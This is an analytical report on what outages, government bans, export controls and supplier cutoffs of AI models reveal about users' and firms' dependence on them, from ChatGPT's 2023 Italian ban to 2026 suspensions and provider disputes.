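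Retail trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages, and the number of trades was 6.3% lower. A typical stock in the sample had about 65 retail trades in five minutes, so the drop was roughly four trades. The result held after leaving out outages shorter than half an hour and days with important economic announcements.

The evidence is still not overwhelming. If outages had no effect, chance alone would produce differences this large about 2% of the time. Trading also looked lower when the researchers treated the day before each outage as the day ChatGPT failed, though not by enough to rule out chance. But Cheng and colleagues had already found a fall in trading among a partly different set of investors, which makes a real effect more likely.

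### What a fall in trading reveals

A fall in trading shows that some investors were using ChatGPT and didn't immediately find a substitute. It doesn't show how many used it or how much they needed it. The same 6.3% fall could come from a few people who stopped almost completely or from many who traded slightly less:

| Share of retail trades normally made by ChatGPT users | Share of those trades missing during an outage |
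|---|---|
| 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 40% | 16% |

The last row may be the most realistic, since surveys cited by Xiaoxue He found that more than 40% of retail investors used generative AI to inform their decisions. If these investors made 40% of the trades, about five out of six of their trades went ahead without ChatGPT. Some may have used a rival chatbot, so the fall might have been larger if every chatbot had failed.

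For comparison, Chong cites earlier research which found that power cuts affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers reduced share turnover by 3% to 7% on the first full day. ChatGPT outages had a similar effect but cut off all of its users, so investors evidently needed ChatGPT much less than they needed electricity.

The missing trades are also a poor measure of economic loss. If an investor buys at three o'clock instead of two because of an outage, the purchase counts as a missing trade during the outage, even if the delay cost nothing. Some of the trades may have been bad ideas. Xiaoxue He found that when ChatGPT was working, selling by retail investors was followed by price movements that later reversed, a sign that those investors had overreacted. During outages, prices were about 9% less volatile and trading was slightly cheaper, so other investors may have been better off.

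Cheng and colleagues also found calmer prices during outages, but think this was because fewer well-informed people were trading. They estimate that AI-assisted trading makes share prices reflect companies' prospects better in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* likewise finds that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages. Economists therefore agree that trading changes when ChatGPT fails, but disagree about whether the market loses anything.

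Hedge funds may offer a better estimate of the cost in money. *Generative AI and Asset Management* finds that funds which adopted generative AI earned 3% to 5% more a year than comparable funds, and uses ChatGPT outages to check whether AI caused the difference. A fund could lose that advantage if AI were withdrawn. But some of its extra profit probably came at the expense of other investors, so the economy would lose less than the fund would.

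All of these studies rely on ChatGPT outages. Xiaoxue He tried to repeat the analysis for rival chatbots but couldn't find complete public records of their failures. A March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic, which LeCompte describes in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, covers outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025. It focuses on outages that coincided with company news and continued after the market closed, and examines how the companies' share prices moved. It also separates severe outages at one provider from outages at several, which could help show whether investors replace one model with another. Investors have fewer alternatives when several models fail together, as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok did on September 3, 2026, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026).

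### Customer service agents and programming students

Outages can also show whether people have learned anything from a tool. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer service agents, some of whom got a tool that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more chats per hour.

When the tool failed, agents who had been using it were still more productive than before they got it. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) notes that those who had followed the tool's suggestions more closely also learned faster, even when it was unavailable. Agents seem to have learned useful answers from the tool that they could then give without it. A company that lost the tool would therefore probably lose less than the full 15% gain at first.

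The loss could grow as agents who had learned from the tool left. Agents who had it from their first day were resolving 2.5 chats per hour after two months, while those who never had it took 8 to 10 months to reach that level. If a call centre with high turnover withdrew the tool permanently, more and more of its agents would have to learn the slower way. An outage of a few hours can't show this, because nearly everyone working that day has already learned from the tool.

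There is less evidence of this kind for programming, and it comes from students. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) studied 113 students on two Python courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. The researchers couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they had it answer each homework question 50 times and measured how closely each student's code resembled the most similar of those answers. They then checked whether ChatGPT had been down while the student was working.

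Students who worked through an outage handed in code that looked less like ChatGPT's, which suggests that at least some of them wrote it themselves instead of waiting. The researchers used these differences to estimate ChatGPT's effect on grades. They found no clear effect on the grade for the question being answered, though that estimate was very imprecise. They estimated that each answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered the grade on later questions by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

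That second estimate seems too large. A student who copied 10 answers could lose as much as 0.6 on every later question, yet the average grade was 0.95. It is more plausible that copying did some harm, but less than this. The students also had three days for each assignment, so during an outage they could wait or work something out. A programmer repairing a website that has just crashed might not have time to do either.

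### Counting complaints about AI services

The network-testing company Ookla has tried to count severe disruptions using Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla analysed 3.72 million US reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services from January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026.

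Ookla counts a severe disruption day when a service gets more than 10 times its median number of daily reports for the whole period. If two products fail on the same day, Ookla counts two days. The four AI products had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

This doesn't mean that AI products became eight times less reliable in a year. Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, when they rose as more people adopted it. Those quiet months cover about 195 of the 471 days and lower the median. If every later day had more reports than any of the early ones, the median day was the 41st quietest of the remaining 276. Claude's threshold was therefore 10 times the number of reports on a day that was unusually quiet for the later period, and as its users multiplied, smaller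 faults could generate enough reports to exceed it.

ChatGPT received about 68,000 reports on December 2, 2025, and had four of the five largest spikes among the AI products. But it already received many reports on ordinary days, so far more people had to report a fault before Ookla counted it.

Complaints are a weak measure of harm. A person may report ChatGPT when the fault is in a login service or the cloud company that hosts it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) points out. Someone who can't get a recipe can file the same report as someone who can't finish a contract. And when an automated program that calls a model stops working, there may be nobody watching to complain.

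### Four working days without language models

Oh, Lee and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean university, asked ten people in South Korea to give up language models for four working days to see what they would do without them (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026). The researchers chose people who used the models often and scored high on a dependence questionnaire. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher.

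The participants kept a diary of the moments when they wanted to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. The diaries contain 200 entries, but the researchers asked each person for at least five a day, which also comes to 200. The total is therefore weak evidence of how often they missed AI.

Some participants put off tasks or gave up on them. One graduate student said, "I've been putting things off," and planned to start once the study was over. An undergraduate gave up organising information that she would normally have given to a model. The DJ found that looking up equipment took so long that it no longer seemed worth doing.

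Other work got done, but less well or more slowly. The graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. The English teacher was nervous about how long it took to find materials, and had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Several participants had forgotten how much effort an ordinary web search takes. They were reluctant to ask other people for help, though two who did found this more useful than asking a model.

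Participants also enjoyed some of the time without AI. They understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and felt that the result was really theirs. Having time for fewer tasks made some of them think about which ones mattered. The graduate student decided that she was a researcher rather than a developer, and that learning to code without AI wasn't worth her time.

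Oh and colleagues studied ten people chosen for their dependence on AI, who can't represent workers in general. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure how much the participants produced. The participants also volunteered, and the undergraduate said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

### Why a short outage can mislead in both directions

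Scaling up the losses from a short outage gives a poor estimate of the losses from a long withdrawal, because people can postpone work until the outage ends. Suppose an analyst writes three reports a week, each taking two hours with AI and eight without. If the model fails one afternoon, she answers her emails and writes the report the next morning, once the model is back, and her employer loses nothing. If the model never comes back, the reports take her 18 extra hours a week.

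An outage can also make a permanent withdrawal look harder than it would be. The analyst may try to write a report by hand that afternoon and struggle, because she is out of practice and has no template. After a few months she might need only five hours per report, which would cut the extra work from 18 hours a week to nine, or her employer might accept shorter reports. She could also switch to another company's model, which few people would bother to set up for a two-hour outage.

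People are less able to wait out longer interruptions. For example, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues report in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts relative to foreign analysts covering the same companies. Even the four days in the Korean study were short enough for participants to plan around. The undergraduate could pick a week without a coding assignment, but if language models disappeared for good, she would have to learn to code.

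## Switch-offs ordered by governments

Users who lose ChatGPT for an afternoon can do other work until it comes back, but if a government orders the switch-off, they may not know whether to wait a week or a year. Italy went without ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, which let economists study an interruption much longer than an outage.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, the Garante, which had acted against Replika two months earlier, announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Citing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, it objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. It also complained that OpenAI didn't properly tell people how it used their data, that it didn't check users' ages, and that a fault in March had exposed some users'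 chat titles and payment details.

OpenAI responded by shutting out users in Italy. Other companies' products that ran on its models, such as GitHub Copilot, kept working.

In April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to resume service in Italy. The company published an explanation of how it used personal data in training and gave Europeans a form for objecting to that use. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. Service returned on April 28. The changes concerned privacy and age checks, so the product was otherwise much the same as before.

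ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, but an article by an Italian developer already described it as an essential part of developers' daily routine.

### What happened to developers' output

Economists tested such claims with GitHub's public records, using a method called difference-in-differences. They compared the change in Italy with the change over the same period in similar countries that had no ban. If output fell by 10% in Italy and 4% in France, they would attribute the 6-point difference to the ban, assuming that output would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries.

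In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared over 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ChatGPT ban and then recovered.

The 50% fall refers only to software releases, which are rare. On a typical day, about 24 in 1,000 developers published one, and the ban seems to have reduced that by 12. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 9% to about 91%. The result also covers only developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Other developers showed no clear change in releases, and neither group showed a clear change in broader measures of activity. A team that postponed a release from Monday to Wednesday would have added to the 50% fall while losing very little work.

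*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a larger study of over 36,000 developers, replaced this paper and added Spain to the comparison. It looked at Monday to Thursday in the week before the ban and the week after, and found no clear overall effect on the amount or quality of developers' output.

Less experienced developers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, even seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their changes, but the gain then shrank. Experienced developers produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other small jobs). Normally about 20 in 1,000 closed an issue on a given day, and the ban reduced that by about eight, though this estimate is only borderline significant.

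Beginners may have benefited from the switch-off because ChatGPT was often wrong about code. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners. The GitHub data can't confirm either explanation, because they don't show who was using ChatGPT.

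Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. The total of each developer's new projects, commits and pull requests fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban, then returned to its earlier level. Among the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2% and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced developers showed no clear change.

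| Study | Time covered after the ban began | Overall effect | Effect on less experienced developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | 5 business days | Releases down about 50% for two days, no clear change in other measures | No separate result by the later paper's definition |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later paper | 4 business days | No clear change, except fewer issues closed | About 10% more likely to produce something for two days |
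| Bonabi and colleagues | 4 weeks of ban, 4 weeks after | Output down 6.4% during the ban | Output down 15.2% |

### Why the studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to show the effect on software, which takes weeks to design, write and test. But their weekly estimates don't show a growing loss. Output was about 8% lower in the first week, close to normal in the second and third, and about 7% lower in the fourth. The fourth week included April 25, a public holiday in Italy that fell on a Tuesday. The study adjusts for the number of working days, but some Italians may also have taken the Monday off.

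The two teams therefore disagree even about the first week. One reason may be that the later paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measures whether a developer did anything on a given day. A developer who makes two commits instead of six still counts as active by that measure, while Bonabi and colleagues would record a large fall. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they counted actions instead. The teams also define beginners differently, though both go by the age of the account, which may be new even if its owner has been programming for 20 years.

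The two papers also disagree about what Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither had launched in Europe, where Bard arrived in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Copilot was available to anyone who paid for it. If many developers had switched to Copilot, output should have fallen less in the programming languages it supported. Output fell by 5.2% in those languages and 8.5% in others, but the difference could be due to chance.

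Many users also found ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in interest in tools for bypassing it, so all of these studies may underestimate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out this problem by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had got around the ban, but Kreitmeir and Raschky's evidence suggests that many already had.

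A 6.4% fall is also larger than it sounds, because it is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT:

| Share of Italian developers who used ChatGPT | Loss per user needed for a 6.4% fall overall |
|---|---|
| 20% | 32% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 11% |

Nobody knows which row is right. A loss of a third seems too large, since developers had to copy code from the chatbot by hand, and especially since some of them could still access it. A small overall loss, perhaps a few per cent, is more plausible. The evidence on who bore it is contradictory.

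The ban may also have slowed learning. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages while it lasted, though this result is less certain than the fall in output. They also credit ChatGPT with a 9.6% gain in "knowledge sharing", such as reviewing other people's code, but that claim is weak. Knowledge sharing didn't clearly fall during the ban. It was higher after ChatGPT returned than in the weeks before the ban, but Italians had ChatGPT in both periods.

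### A 9% gap in share returns

Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously than one would expect from the developers' records. Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms.

This doesn't mean the exposed firms lost 9% of their output or profits. A share price depends on what investors expect a firm to earn over many years, so it can fall in anticipation of losses that never happen. Suppose a company is worth €1 billion and makes a profit of €60 million a year. A 9% fall takes €90 million off its value. The company makes less than €5 million in four weeks, so losing all its profit during the ban would explain only about a twentieth of the fall.

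The rest would have to come from investors' fears about the future. They didn't know that ChatGPT would be back in four weeks, and they may have worried that the ban would last for years or that Italy would restrict other AI products. Some of the gap could also have had nothing to do with the ban, since firms exposed to AI differ from other firms in many ways. The 9% is therefore a sign of how much some investors thought generative AI would matter to these firms, and is not a sound estimate of what four weeks without ChatGPT cost them.

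### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department placed both under export controls because of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the two models. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's noncitizen employees.

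OpenAI complied with the Italian order by blocking people in Italy. The order to Anthropic was aimed at foreigners, but blocking people outside the United States wouldn't have been enough to comply. The law firm Steptoe explains that under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. All other Claude models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, the most capable of them.

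The shutdown quickly reached other companies' products. Amazon's cloud service revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub had added Fable 5 to Copilot on the day of its release and suspended it there on June 12 (GitHub, 2026).

*Duo* (2026), from GitLab, another software development site, contains the clearest record of what customers experienced. People who had selected Fable 5 in GitLab's chat assistant got an error message and had to choose another model by hand, because the assistant didn't switch automatically. Errors continued at a high rate until GitLab's engineers removed Fable 5 from the service. The interruption may have lasted less than a minute for people who knew what was wrong, but others could have wasted much of an evening.

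Most publicly documented effects on customers are of this kind. Companies may have had more serious trouble that they didn't disclose, but few had had time to become dependent on Fable 5. GitHub was introducing it gradually. For business customers, an administrator had to turn it on and accept that Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days, which other Claude models in Copilot didn't require.

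Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But few people with access to Fable 5 can have built much that depended on it in three days.

Some firms could still have been disrupted without ever deciding to adopt Claude Fable 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. A program set up this way could have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday and failed on Friday. A program tied to an older version would have kept working, whereas such programs are the ones that fail when a provider retires old versions.

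According to the same article, even if Anthropic had found a way to let Americans back in, a firm with foreign employees would have had to find every internal tool that sent requests to Fable 5 in the background, as well as checking who could log in to Claude. Otherwise, those employees could have used the model through such a tool without knowing it.

### A more restricted model returns

The government allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, 19 days after the order.

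Anthropic had added a stricter filter to the version of Fable 5 that customers got back. When the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Within days, some users were complaining that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and wouldn't answer basic questions about biology, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

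These are only complaints, and nobody seems to have compared the two versions systematically. But a company that had found Fable 5 good enough in June tests would have been wise to retest it in July. If the filter now sent some of the company's requests to Opus 4.8, the company had lost part of what it adopted even though the suspension was over.

The same article describes the order as the first time a government suspended general access to a model. This is true only of worldwide suspensions, because Italy had suspended general access to ChatGPT within its borders three years earlier.

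### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments have restricted products from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, and on January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing the data. By then the app had disappeared from Italian app stores.

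In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea at the privacy regulator's recommendation, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed in late April, after the company changed how it handled personal data. Other governments, including Australia's and Taiwan's, banned DeepSeek from official devices but did not restrict private use.

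Stopping new downloads of a product causes little disruption, because people who already depend on it keep it while few others start. But as with Luka's compromise over Replika, existing users remain exposed to any harm.

We can learn little from these measures about how disruptive it is to lose a *model*. DeepSeek had published the parameters of its best-known model, R1, and American companies such as Microsoft soon offered it from their own servers. A developer could use R1 without sending any data to DeepSeek. Someone who only wanted a chatbot could open ChatGPT, which Italians couldn't do in April 2023.

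### Chatbots during China's university entrance exams

The shortest of these switch-offs lasts only during exam hours. More than 13 million students registered for China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, in June 2025. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other companies turned off chatbot features that recognise and answer photographed exam questions.

It isn't clear that the government ordered this switch-off. The companies told users who tried the feature that it was off to keep the exam fair, but they don't seem to have published any official instruction. Officials may have asked them privately, or each may have feared being the company whose chatbot helped students cheat.

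People who weren't taking the exam also lost the feature, such as a shopper who wanted to photograph a label and have it explained. But the exam lasts a few days, its dates are public well in advance, and most people could wait until the evening. Competing companies also had little to lose by switching off together, since users couldn't move to a rival that still offered the feature, and every company would restore it within hours.

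### Notice, scope, length and substitutes

The cases differ in almost everything that affects the cost of a withdrawal:

| Case | Notice to users | Who lost access | Length | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | None | Everyone in Italy | 4 weeks | Copilot for coding, few rival chatbots |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | None | All customers worldwide | 19 days | Older Claude models and rivals' models |
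| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Almost none | People in Italy, mainly those without the app | No end date set | Rival chatbots, and the same model from other hosts |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | None | New users of the app | About 10 weeks | The website, and rival chatbots |
| Photo features in China, 2025 | No formal notice, but public exam dates | All users of the affected chatbots | Exam hours over a few days | Few among the main Chinese chatbots |

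Users got much less notice in these cases than when a provider retires a model. A regulator who believes a product is leaking data or helping attackers has reason not to leave it running for another 60 days. But without notice, customers have no time to prepare a replacement, so such orders will tend to cause more interruption than planned retirements. The Pentagon, by contrast, gave itself six months to remove Claude.

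An order's geographic scope affects both how well it works and how much harm it does. A ban in one country is easy to get around, which reduces both the harm to users and the protection the regulator wanted. It can also put local firms at a disadvantage against foreign competitors who still have the product. The worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 was much harder to evade, and it treated competitors alike because none of them had the model.

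ChatGPT had been out for four months when Italy lost access to it, and Fable 5 had been out for three days when it was withdrawn. In 2023 people also mostly used ChatGPT by typing into a website, and far fewer programs and agents were built around OpenAI's models than now. The small losses in Italy are therefore a poor guide to the effects of the same ban today.

The length of a switch-off is the hardest part for a customer to deal with, because nobody knows it at the start. Suppose a firm loses four hours of work on every working day without Fable 5, and moving to another model would take 40 hours of work, split among enough people to finish in one day. The firm would lose 44 hours by moving at once, including the four it loses that day without the model. It would lose fewer by waiting if the model returned within 10 working days, and more if the model was gone for 12 or longer. Fable 5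 was gone for 12 working days, not counting any holidays, so the firm would have saved four hours by moving at once. But Anthropic had called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible, which gave its customers a reason to wait.

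## Withdrawing one model compared with withdrawing a capability

Companies that lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could wait or switch to another model, because Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models were still running. The shutdown could have been far worse without those alternatives.

Suppose an insurance company uses a model to summarise claims, and its staff need 30 extra hours a day without it. If a second provider's model is ready to take over, the company might lose one hour. If its lawyers and security staff need six weeks to approve another model, it loses 900 hours. If no comparable model exists anywhere, the loss continues until the company hires more people or accepts doing less.

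### What a substitute needs

A substitute can take over only if it does the job about as well and its provider has enough spare computing capacity. The customer must also be allowed to use it and have software that can call it.

Some work needs a more capable substitute than other work. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. On an index that combines eight tests, the models people used for programming in late 2025 scored 0.51 on average and those used for translation 0.32, while the best available scored more than 0.7. Models scoring roughly 0.6 or less handled about 90% of the text on OpenRouter. Most of these customers would therefore have noticed little if only the very best models had disappeared.

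Computing capacity is easier to overlook. Suppose three providers of equal size each use 70% of their capacity. If one fails and all its customers move, the other two need 105% of what they have. They could absorb the extra work only if all three normally ran at two thirds of capacity or less. If two failed, the limit would be one third. Providers that retire old models to free up hardware are unlikely to leave that much of it idle. A firm that tests its fallback on an ordinary day won't discover the problem, because other firms aren't switching to their fallbacks at the same time.

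A model that works well can still be ruled out for lack of approval. The coding tool Cursor built its own model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Such a model offers some protection against American suppliers, who can't withdraw it. But Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

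The software problem is the easiest to solve in advance. OpenRouter standardizes requests to different models and lets developers name a fallback model. It charges a 5.5% fee on the credits they buy. But it can't rewrite a prompt that suits only one model, so developers still have to test the fallback's answers.

### Claude users moved to the next Claude

OpenRouter removes most of the software barrier to switching models, so it is a good place to see whether customers treat them as interchangeable. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use of 249 models there from January to April 2025 and looked at what happened when a new one came out.

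When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of DeepSeek's model, GPT-4o and Llama hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained customers quickly, but without visibly taking them from other models.

Users stayed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet even though it cost more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored lower on a well-known coding test. Claude cost $3 per million tokens (the pieces of text that providers bill for), compared with $1.25 for Gemini, and scored 60.4% to Gemini's 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the tests didn't measure, a strong brand, or a better fit with particular coding tools. If Claude were withdrawn, people who had stayed out of habit would lose little, while people whose tools were built around it would have real work to do. We can't distinguish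 these two groups in the data, which cover only how customers respond when a model arrives. They may respond differently when one is withdrawn.

A model's closest substitute often seems to come from the same company. After retirements, only 8% of the developers in Kim's study who named their new model had moved to another provider. If a provider withdraws only its latest model, most customers can go back to the previous one, but they lose that option if a government excludes the provider.

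Much of the use of AI models can shift to other models within several months. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its traffic, and none had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed for switching between models, and many write code or run role-play characters. A bank with one approved supplier would probably switch much more slowly.

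### Most firms with two models rely on one

Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which show firms' actual use rather than their survey answers. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of the firms using several models sent more than 90% of their work to one of them, so fewer than 25% of all firms spread their work more evenly. The researchers conclude that most firms were trying models out rather than relying on several.

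Even these figures overstate how well firms had protected themselves against losing a provider. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm with two models could easily have had only one supplier.

A model that handles 5% of a firm's work can still be useful in an emergency. If the model comes from another company, the firm has already signed a contract, passed a security review and written code to call it. But the firm may not have adapted the prompts for its main work to that model, and the provider may limit sudden increases in requests, so the firm can't count on switching within minutes.

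Surveys also suggest that firms seldom leave a provider. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed providers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. These figures appear to come from a survey by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, so they deserve less weight than the Azure records.

The same paper reports that OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. A growing market can explain how shares shifted this much with so little switching. If total spending tripled, a provider whose share fell from 50% to 27% would still sell 62% more than before. Firms seem to have added providers rather than replaced them, which should make it easier to lose one, as long as the new provider can do the old one's work. A firm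 that uses Claude for code and ChatGPT for customer emails may have no fallback for either job.

### The outage of September 3, 2026

Having two providers helps only if they don't fail together. On the morning of September 3, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all did, as ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* recounts. (The OECD's account also lists Gemini.)

Anthropic reported errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, affecting Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. OpenAI's problems began at about 7:43, and xAI reported problems with Grok the same morning. OpenAI marked its fault as resolved at 9:15, Anthropic at 9:16 and xAI at 10:05. For about an hour and a half, people switching between ChatGPT and Claude could have found errors on both.

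One explanation is that the companies shared computing sites. SpaceX, which owns xAI, said an outage at its data centre in Memphis had affected Grok, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's first large computing site there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime on their clouds, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

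Users on X suggested instead that people who had lost Claude and Grok crowded onto ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since OpenAI's trouble began 80 minutes after Anthropic's. But OpenAI blamed a "routing error". Extra traffic could have triggered that error, or the timing could have been a coincidence. Outsiders can't tell which without OpenAI's traffic figures.

Only the cause of Grok's failure is well established, because SpaceX confirmed it. The Memphis outage probably contributed to Anthropic's errors too, but SpaceX didn't name the partners it was apologising to, and Anthropic also rents capacity elsewhere. There is no direct evidence that crowding brought down ChatGPT.

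Both explanations give customers reason to worry. A firm that used Claude and kept Grok as its fallback would have had contracts with two companies but might have depended on one site in Memphis. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that firms need to look beyond their AI providers to the infrastructure those providers use. Firms can't easily do that when providers don't explain their outages.

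### Suppliers that cut off their customers

A provider can also withdraw a model from one business while still selling it to nearly everyone else. This happened in June 2025 to Windsurf, a coding tool, whose chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic gave less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all the Claude capacity it sold directly to the company. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

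Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other hosts, but not enough. It stopped offering Claude to free users unless they connected their own Anthropic account, and it promoted Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, another maker of coding agents, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf then got Claude back. The tool survived, but nobody can separate the effect of losing Claude from the effects of the company's other changes that summer.

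Cursor had more time. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor on August 14, 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to the tool. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken them before. It proposed to end access on November 12, with the longest notice its contract allowed, and said it wouldn't give Cursor new models in the meantime.

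Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of the tool's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Truell had reason to play down the damage, and the loss could still matter a lot to the developers who used those models. But Cursor had become popular partly because it let developers choose among many companies' models, so most developers could have kept working as before.

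Developers could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI account or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. They would still have lost the Cursor features that work only with models Cursor itself supplies, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*.

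Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext. When one provider withdraws, its rivals have a commercial reason to fill the gap quickly, but they can't if they also have to withdraw the same capability.

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On November 12 it extended access without setting a new date, and on December 2 it announced an agreement with SpaceX to keep its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers also got the newer GPT-6 models, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. OpenAI credited technical progress and stronger protections on how others use its models. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*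 relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data centre customer.

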